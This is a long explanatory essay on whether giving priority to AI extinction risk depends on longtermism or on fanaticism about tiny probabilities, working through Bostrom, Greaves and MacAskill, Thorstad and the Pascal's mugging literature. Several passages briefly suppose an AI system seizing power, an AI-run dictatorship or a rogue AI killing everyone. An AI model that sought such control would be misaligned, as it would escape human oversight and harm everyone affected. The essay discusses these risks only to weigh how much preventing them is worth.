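# Whether prioritizing AI extinction risk requires longtermism or fanaticism

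## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human being. People who want governments, donors or researchers to give it priority make two arguments. The *astronomical-value argument* is that extinction would prevent all the lives that could follow ours, and those lives could be so numerous and so good that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. The *present-people argument* is that the risk deserves priority even if we count only the deaths of people alive now and weigh them with the tests that governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

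Critics mostly target the astronomical-value argument. An AFP article in the Taipei Times (2023) said longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, had helped frame the AI debate around extinction. The critics it cited think this is dangerous and distracts from data theft and biased algorithms. One of them, the former longtermist Emile Torres, said the philosophy rests on the kind of principles that people once used to justify mass murder.

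The writer Cory Doctorow makes a different complaint in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He had shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who insisted that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow likens this to Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because an eternity in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. He objects that nobody can tell when the wager is lost, because superhuman AI has not arrived after more than $1.4 trillion of spending and believers can always ask for more. But that money was spent on building AI, not on precautions. Doctorow also doubts that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, so much of his disagreement with Bengio is about how likely the danger is.

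Defenders reply that the danger is likely enough to worry anyone. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan draws on conversations with people who work in AI safety about how likely they thought extinction was within a decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and none of them cited a one-in-a-sextillion chance and appealed to the size of the future. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a given person has red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda says he does not really identify as a longtermist and gives present people more weight than distant future ones, but sees basically no important implications of this for what he does.

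### Expected value, longtermism and fanaticism

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Scott Alexander gives an example in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that doesn't count future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 7 billion people has an expected value of 7,000 lives, so someone who ranks options by expected value alone would choose it over saving 6,000 people for certain. Alexander estimates that saving 7,000 lives through very effective global health charities would cost $30 million. He doubts that anyone asks for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely, because nobody can reliably calculate numbers that low and because the money could probably buy a much larger reduction.

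*Longtermism* is the view that making the long-run future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now face, according to the publisher of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Strong longtermism is the claim that long-run effects matter most. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) states this more precisely. It claims that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now.

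On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. People who never come into being lose nothing, so extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people it kills. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99.9% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people regard the two as similar disasters, but he considered the second far worse because survivors of the first could rebuild. For someone who counts only present people, the second war is worse only because it also kills the remaining 0.1%.

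*Fanaticism* is a claim about gambles and does not specify whose lives count. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a gamble yielding V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. He gives the example of a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on speculative physics with a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value theory favours the physics even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and a large enough finite number of lives would give the same result. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a negative counterpart, which is closer to the case of extinction: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme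 disaster is worse.

Longtermism and fanaticism are independent. A person can hold that future generations matter enormously and still refuse to give up a certain good for a one-in-10^100 chance of helping them. Such a person will fund work against extinction only if it appreciably reduces the risk. A person can also be a fanatic about benefits to people alive now. Wilkinson points out that expected value theory implies fanaticism under narrow person-affecting views, and under many other theories of value, as long as there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. A fanatic of this kind might let one person die for a tiny chance of giving another an unimaginably long and happy life.

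If people have ordinary lifespans, counting only present people limits how much good an action can do. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone is worth 0.008 lives in expectation, and even a fanatic would have little reason to pursue it. Counting future people raises that limit, which is why longtermism and fanaticism so often appear together. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case for strong longtermism survives several changes to their ethical assumptions, but they identify the treatment of very small probabilities as an assumption that "may be essential". One can therefore be a longtermist without being a fanatic and still find that a particular argument for strong longtermism needs both premises.

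Governments use other tools. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the money value of preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, such as by buying smoke alarms, or from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, which is what 10,000 people would pay in total if each gave $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. *Cost-benefit analysis* (CBA) compares a policy's benefits, valued in money and discounted over time, with its costs. At 7% a year, the higher of two discount rates that the White House's regulatory office has told agencies to use, a $100 benefit counts as about $51 if it is ten years away and about 12 cents if it is a century away. An analyst who follows these rules therefore gives the far future very little weight.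 Even so, Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, conclude that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

### Three probabilities

People who argue about whether concern for AI risk is "Pascalian" often have different numbers in mind. *Baseline risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more to prevent it. *Risk reduction* is the number of percentage points by which a policy, or all work of one kind combined, lowers the baseline risk. *Difference-making probability* is the chance that one person's work or donation prevents the catastrophe.

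The risk of a catastrophe can be much larger than one person's *difference-making probability*, the chance that their work prevents it. Shulman and Thornley put the baseline risk of a *global catastrophe* from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over a decade, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An *existential catastrophe*, by contrast, is any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, but a war that killed billions and from which the survivors could recover would not. Shulman and Thornley expect a package of government measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. As an illustration, if 10,000 people did the work and shared the credit for a 0.1-point reduction equally, each would have a difference-making probability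 of one in ten million.

It is unclear whether one in ten million counts as a Pascalian probability. Brennan thinks people reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 10,000 but get confused at around 1 in a billion, and one in ten million falls between the two. Multiplied by 5 billion deaths, it gives 500 lives in expectation, all of people alive at the time of the catastrophe. Someone who rejects fanaticism might accept or refuse that gamble, depending on where they think probabilities become too small to act on.

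The defenders' favourite reply, that 10% is an ordinary probability, answers only critics who think the catastrophe itself is too unlikely to worry about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, makes this point against his own side in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet in return for a promise of something vastly valuable and wildly improbable. Thornley argues that whether a situation is a mugging depends on the chance that you make a difference. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin to land heads in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but you should still refuse, because the chance that the stranger can do anything about it is negligible.

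Thornley nevertheless believes that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough, because the outcome is still open and anyone is at most about four personal connections away from presidents and the heads of AI laboratories. This is a reason to think the chance is higher than the mugger's, but it is not an estimate, and one reader of Thornley's post reasonably asked for one. Another reader added that AI safety work can also make things worse, as people in the field say of each other's projects. If so, the relevant number is the chance of averting the catastrophe minus the chance of causing it.

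Brennan's reply works better for regulation, which the post goes on to defend. A legislature that bans the deployment of unsafe AI systems acts for a whole country, and it has to consider how much the law would reduce the risk, not how much any one campaigner helped to pass it.

The astronomical-value argument also depends on the probability that the future will be vast, which is uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario to which one gives any credence tends to largely determine the expected number of future people. A high baseline risk does not raise the probability of a vast future and, if anything, lowers it.

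### What "priority" can mean

In its weakest sense, prioritizing AI risk means spending more on it than the world does now. Carl Shulman made a case of this kind in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris 2021). He argued that the risk of a disaster that kills billions is alarmingly high, that reducing it is affordable, and that it deserves effort even if we place no special value on the long-term future. This argument requires comparing the costs of the measures with their benefits, but doesn't require comparing them with work on malaria or any other cause.

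In a more demanding sense, prioritizing AI risk means treating it as the best use of the next dollar. Whether it is depends on how it compares with other causes, and the answer changes as money comes in, because the cheapest and most promising projects get funded first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, one commenter under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that, at the level spending will reach, an extra dollar will achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar of the first billion. The commenter thought that common-sense ethics already supports doing far more about existential risk, but that making it the *top* priority probably requires valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, or more. That view still depends on a premise about future people, though a much weaker one than strong longtermism.

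Finally, some people use "prioritizing" to mean that AI risk overrides nearly everything else. Shulman and Thornley think the astronomical-value argument leads to this view if governments base policy on it, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Longtermists need not go so far. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two versions of longtermism. On the minimal version, work against a few risks to the far future has very high value at the current margin in a small set of choices. The expansive version would settle almost every choice, and much of the criticism of longtermism targets it.

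Greaves and MacAskill hold that their argument applies equally to a society spending its resources, an individual giving money away and an individual choosing a career. But if only present people count, the right priority can depend on who is choosing. A commenter in the same Forum thread thinks that the US government should spend more on existential risk just to protect its own citizens, but that a donor who cares only about near-term benefits would quite possibly save lives more cheaply through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. These judgements are consistent because the government and the donor face different prices. A US agency may pay up to about $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, while a donor can do it for around $4,000 with bednets, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. A project could therefore be worth funding for the agency even if it cost almost 3,000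 times as much per death prevented as the donor's alternative.

A person choosing a career has to think about difference-making probability more than either of them, because they have only one working life. Shulman and Thornley note that a safer world is in many people's self-interest, but few people have a self-interested reason to work for one, since whoever does the work bears a large share of the burden and receives a small share of the benefits. A programme of AI safety research can therefore be worth its cost to self-interested taxpayers and still give hardly anyone a selfish reason to join it. Those who join need some concern for other people, but that concern need not extend beyond people alive today.

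## The argument from the size of the future

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley begin the astronomical-value argument with the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future. They add the moral claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens, so the value at stake grows in proportion to the number of people who could ever live.

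### Bostrom's two calculations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this argument twice, first in a paper about delays in settling space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people a very advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Computers powered by one star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10^17, so the supercluster could run some 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

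Bostrom argued that for standard utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down the settlement of space by years or decades at most, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

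The second version counts only future lives on Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then do as much good in expectation as saving 100 million people.

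Bostrom then considers a much larger future, in which most minds run on computers and together live the equivalent of 10^52 ordinary human lives. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, but says that reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10^20 lives. His inputs multiply out to 10^30, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which suggests that the argument depends little on exact figures when the numbers are this large.

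Bostrom derives from these sums a rule he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral goals.

### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety

Bostrom's calculations show that small reductions in risk could be very valuable, but they don't include the cost of achieving them. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that cost and compare the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk with that of bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate the size of the future in six scenarios by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many people it could support.

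| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

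Someone who gives even a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way must add 10^32 lives to the expected total for that possibility alone. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24, and they use this as their main figure. They understand why a reader would distrust an argument that depends entirely on small credences in speculative scenarios, so they repeat every calculation with 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest figure assumes zero credence in digital minds or space settlement.

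For AI, they assume a 0.1% probability of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, although they report that experts tend to say 1% to 10%. They judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. At that rate, $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying that reduction by 10^24 future lives gives a trillion expected lives saved per $100. With 10^18 future lives the figure is a million, and with 10^14 it is 100, which is still 4,000 times as many as the same money saves through bednets.

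On the cautious figure of 10^14 future lives, spending on other risks does much less good than spending on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill value $100 of pandemic preparedness at 0.02 lives and $100 of further asteroid detection at 0.00003. Of the opportunities they quantify for future spending, only AI safety beats bednets without assuming digital minds or space settlement. It also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves, and the figure of 1% per $1 billion is their own judgement.

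Their result would not hold if the risk from AI were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. On the cautious figure, $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. Their estimate also applies to spending levels in 2021, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They say they aren't sure strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

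### What happens without each premise

The argument has five premises: extra good lives make the world better; a benefit doesn't count for less merely because it comes later; the future is large and good in expectation; present actions can have lasting effects; and one should follow expected value however small the probabilities.

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, if extra lives add nothing, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this would put it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing it very important but not overriding. Greaves and MacAskill's figures lead to a similar conclusion. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, their $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. Even this is too high, because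 they spread the risk over a century and most people alive today will die of something else in that time. But the 0.1% chance of catastrophe they assume is deliberately low. At 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite, the same sum would save 0.4 lives per $100, 16 times as many as bednets. Even very cautious estimates are therefore enough to prioritize AI risk if the first premise is true, but without it the ranking depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and what it costs to prevent one.

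Both papers offer ways for the stakes to be very large even if extra lives have no value. Bostrom thinks there is at least a 1% chance that medical advances will let some people now alive survive to enjoy the settlement of space. Their lives might then be so long and good that present people would lose an astronomical amount through extinction. But this argument changes the advice, because someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh safety against speed, since some of those people will die of old age during any delay. Bostrom took up this trade-off again in 2026.

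Greaves and MacAskill point out that the universe could still be populated after an AI catastrophe. An AI system that seized power might create a vast population of digital minds, or a dictator might use AI to rule a large human population indefinitely. Preventing such outcomes would make future lives better without much changing their number, and many people who see no value in adding lives still want future lives to go well. The reply doesn't work on "narrow" person-affecting views, on which outcomes that contain different people can't be compared, but Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible for that reason. The reply also partly changes the subject, because it supports preventing bad AI-controlled futures but doesn't show that extinction itself would be worse than the deaths it involves.

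Some reasons to care about extinction don't depend on counting lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Such loyalty gives everyone a reason to prevent extinction, but its strength can't be multiplied by an estimate of future lives such as 10^14.

*Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the intuition behind the premise about time with the familiar example of someone who leaves a shard of glass where a child will step on it. It makes little difference whether the child is alive today or will be born in a hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers accept the premise, although only 38% of the economists in one survey of specialists did.

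The argument depends heavily on this agreement. If each life in their cautious future of 10 billion lives a century were discounted by 1% for every year until it begins, the total value today would be only 10 billion lives, even if the future never ended. The benefit of $100 of AI safety work would fall from 100 lives to 0.01, less than the benefit of spending $100 on bednets. Space settlement wouldn't change this, because 10,000 years of discounting at 1% divides the value of everything later by about 10^43, and the whole population of a biological Milky Way is only 10^36.

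Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest constant discount rate would defeat their argument. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the argument from the size of the future could survive some discounting. That may be true if the discount levels off, but it can't be if the annual rate is constant, since he estimates in his later paper that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources available to it.

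Pessimism about the size of the future weakens the argument less than one might expect, since a 50% chance that no future people will exist only halves their expected number. By contrast, a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies the cautious estimate by 100. Pessimism about the quality of future lives is a more serious problem. If those lives will be bad on average, a larger future makes survival worse, and preventing extinction does astronomical harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on AI safety would still be worthwhile, because it could improve a long future that will happen anyway. This is again an argument about what kind of future AI brings, and someone who thinks the future will be bad can accept it without wanting to prevent extinction.

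The effects of most actions soon become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who, unaware of what science would later do for people, might have backed the violent spread of Christianity. To find effects that don't fade, they look for *persistent states*, conditions that, once reached, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They think survival is another, and if the world is about to settle into one or the other, a small influence now could make a permanent difference.

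In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. They deny that extinction stands apart from other disasters in the way Parfit thought when he compared a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Extinction would be permanent, but humanity could escape it this century and still die out in the next.

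### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad builds his objection on this possibility. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he grants his opponents their ethics, including expected value and the value of extra lives, but denies that a high risk of catastrophe makes prevention more valuable. Many people who think prevention has astronomical value also think the danger is great. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that these two beliefs are in tension.

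He starts with a model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life is worth *v*, each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1−r, the chance of surviving the next as well is (1−r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1−r) + v(1−r)^2 + v(1−r)^3 + … = v(1−r)/r.

When the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. When it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

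Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1−f)r, while later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by f×r. Survival brings this century's value plus the value of the future beyond it, which together come to v/r. The policy therefore gains (f×r)×(v/r) = f×v, whatever the value of r. In a more dangerous world the policy removes more risk, but there is less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% gains half a century's value, and so does halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's value.

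Thorstad then tries changes that might restore the larger figure. One is to measure reductions in percentage points instead of fractions, but this makes things worse for pessimists, because removing a tenth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

One could also suppose that later centuries will be better or more populous. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might during steady expansion through space, 60.5v. If the risk is instead 0.2%, a 10% cut gains 50v, 49,950v and about 75 million v, respectively. Growth can therefore make prevention astronomically valuable, but mostly on the view that the risk is low.

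The last change lets the policy reduce the risk in every future century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45 centuries.

A gain can be large without being astronomical. If a century holds 10 billion lives, removing one percentage point from a 20% risk gains a twentieth of a century, or 500 million lives. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion removes a thousandth of a percentage point, which gains 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is about twice the figure for bednets. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk could be "quite valuable" at the current margin. His objection removes the huge multiplier that made the choice between AI safety and bednets look easy, so anyone comparing the two has to study the costs and probabilities.

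Thorstad's model also shows that the most cautious estimate of the future's size, Greaves and MacAskill's 10^14 lives, depends on a low long-term risk of extinction. The estimate equals 10,000 centuries of 10 billion lives each. For humanity to last that long in expectation, a constant risk would have to be about 0.01% per century. Anyone who uses this estimate and believes that this century's risk is one in six must therefore expect the risk to fall very far.

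### Will a safer period follow?

The view that it will has a name, the *time of perils hypothesis*: existential risk is high now, but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. In Thorstad's version of the model, the high risk r lasts for N centuries, after which the risk in each century is a lower figure, s. A safe future is worth v(1−s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

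f×v×[1−(1−r)^N] + f×r×(1−r)^(N−1)×v(1−s)/s.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period and cannot exceed one century's value. The second part comes from the greater chance of reaching the safe period. The table gives the total, in centuries of value, for a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
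| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

If the danger never passes, the same policy gains 0.1 centuries. If the danger passes after one century and the risk settles at 0.01% per century, the policy gains about 200 centuries, or 2,000 times as much. A high risk now does strengthen the argument in this case, since doubling r roughly doubles the gain. But the gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

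So an astronomical gain requires a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting either. The astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this idea lacks detail and tests one part of it, greater unity between nations. A government responsible for everyone would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a government with 5% of the world's people, but less than seven times as much as India's or China's, since each country has over 15%. Even if unity cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, our 10% reduction would gain only about two centuries.

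Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model offers a more developed argument. In the model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers into producing safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a safer period, but he has three doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous; for example, someone could use a method for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth. And real societies are far from optimal, because each country would rather leave protecting the world to others.

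Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about one in 10,000 a century, against one in six for total risk. A rogue AI or a group that released an engineered pathogen could probably reach Mars as well. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but not for thousands of years, and humanity would probably not survive that long if every century remained dangerous. For total risk to be as low as 0.01% a century, as in the most favourable row of the table, almost every danger that people create would have to disappear, because Ord's estimate for natural risk alone is already about that high.

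The remaining argument is that advanced AI would bring safety, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside as too large for his paper. For anyone concerned with AI, it is the most important of the four arguments. An AI system powerful enough to kill everyone could, if it shared human aims, stop the release of a pathogen or prevent a nuclear war. Such a system could also arrive soon, which would keep the dangerous period short.

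Bostrom gives reasons to think the risk would stay low afterwards. A civilisation close to the limits of possible technology has few dangerous inventions left to discover. It could ask superintelligent advisers to foresee threats, and it would probably have worked out how to get rival powers to cooperate.

But a powerful AI system doesn't guarantee any of this. Bostrom warns that advanced technology could leave humanity split into competing factions, or vulnerable to competition among machine intelligences. A single ruler would remove that danger but create another. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses AI police and an AI army to prevent any rebellion, and who eventually hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Such a regime might last as long as civilisation does, and they count it as a catastrophe. The argument therefore requires AI to end the other dangers and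 also leave people with good lives, and the case for the second is weaker.

Even a small chance of a safe future greatly raises the value of the policy. Someone who gives the best case in the table a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the danger to continue at 20%, should value the policy at about 20 centuries. At a 1% chance, the value is about two centuries, still twenty times as much as with no hope of safety. Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who think a safe future is almost impossible. Everyone else must reduce the value of prevention in proportion to their doubts, but a person who started from 10^14 lives can reduce it a lot and still consider prevention very valuable.

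### When the argument needs tiny probabilities

The last premise is that one should follow expected value at any probability. How much this premise matters depends on the size of the risk reduction. Suppose a government programme would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and cautiously assume 10^14 future lives. The programme would do as much good in expectation as saving a trillion people, and it would have a one-in-100 chance of saving humanity. People routinely act on chances of that size. If the future will be that large only if a safe period follows, and there is a 10% chance of such a period, the programme would still have a one-in-1,000 chance of securing that future.

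Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million can therefore support the programme because of the size of the future, but they need longtermist values to do so. If they counted only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected benefit would be at most 80 million lives, which is 12,500 times smaller but still a very good reason to act.

A one-percentage-point reduction is possible only if the baseline risk is at least 1%, which is ten times the figure Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI. On their numbers, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They argue that acting on this chance isn't fanatical either, since cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death and it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet.

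They are less confident about individuals. If a donor's effect is proportional to the size of the gift, $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and they doubt that any everyday decision depends on a chance that small. They regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively think it doesn't fail this way, partly because people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable and partly because the theories that reject such gambles also have serious problems.

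This kind of defence does not work for Bostrom's most extreme example. A reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10^-20. With 10^14 future lives, it would be worth a millionth of one life. It becomes valuable only if the future might contain something like 10^52 lives, and then only to someone who accepts expected value reasoning however small the probability.

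Even when a programme would reduce extinction risk by a large amount, the argument for it can depend on tiny probabilities if it uses an enormous estimate of the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill note that one can reach their middle estimate, 10^18 lives, by giving a one-in-a-billion chance to biological humans settling the Solar System and no chance to anything larger. On these assumptions, a programme that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point has only a one-in-100-billion chance of securing that settlement. People who reject fanaticism should leave such possibilities out and use the estimate of 10^14 lives, on which the programme still saves a trillion lives in expectation.

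## Pascal's mugging and the theory of tiny probabilities

Much of the debate about fanaticism starts from a story about an unarmed mugger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, a stranger asks for $5 and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

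The stranger is almost certainly lying, but as the number of threatened victims grows, the probability that the threat is real may not fall fast enough to offset the higher stakes. Under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. Magic powers take many bits to describe, but the number of victims takes very few, because a short program can generate it. The stranger can therefore enlarge the threat enormously while barely reducing its probability. Yudkowsky had no intention of paying, but he worried that an AI system built to follow these rules would pay, since it would lack whatever instinct makes people dismiss the stranger. He admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

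In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) to the mugger having magic powers and using them to keep any promise he makes. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be worth one happy day in expectation, the same as the wallet. The mugger offers 100 times as many, so the expected gain from accepting is nearly 100 happy days. Pascal maximizes expected value and can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

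This version is easier to escape, because Pascal can trust the mugger less. If his credence is one in 10^19, the same offer is worth a tenth of a day, and he should keep his wallet. But nobody can tell credences this small apart by introspection. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the dialogue, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

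Pascal could also refuse to name a probability until he hears the promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let him try a rule on which the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000). The promise's expected value then stays below a millionth of a day, however large the promise is. But their mugger says that 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected value grow without limit again. Pascal now needs a rule on which the probability falls faster as the promise grows, and his only reason for adopting one is that he wants to keep his wallet. If the probability falls fast enough, the rule also makes people ignore evidence, as Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Someone whose initial probability for a huge promise is small enough should go on disbelieving it even after the stranger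 conjures up a giant silhouette.

### A mugger who has read about existential risk

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to existential risk instead of magic. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and hands him some research, including Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. He claims that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's ale is also developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy him a pint.

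Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a probability of one in a quadrillion. With 10^16 lives at stake, buying the pint saves 10 lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That still leaves 0.1 lives, or 2,000 days at 20,000 days per life (the dialogue has 200, apparently a slip), and he buys the pint.

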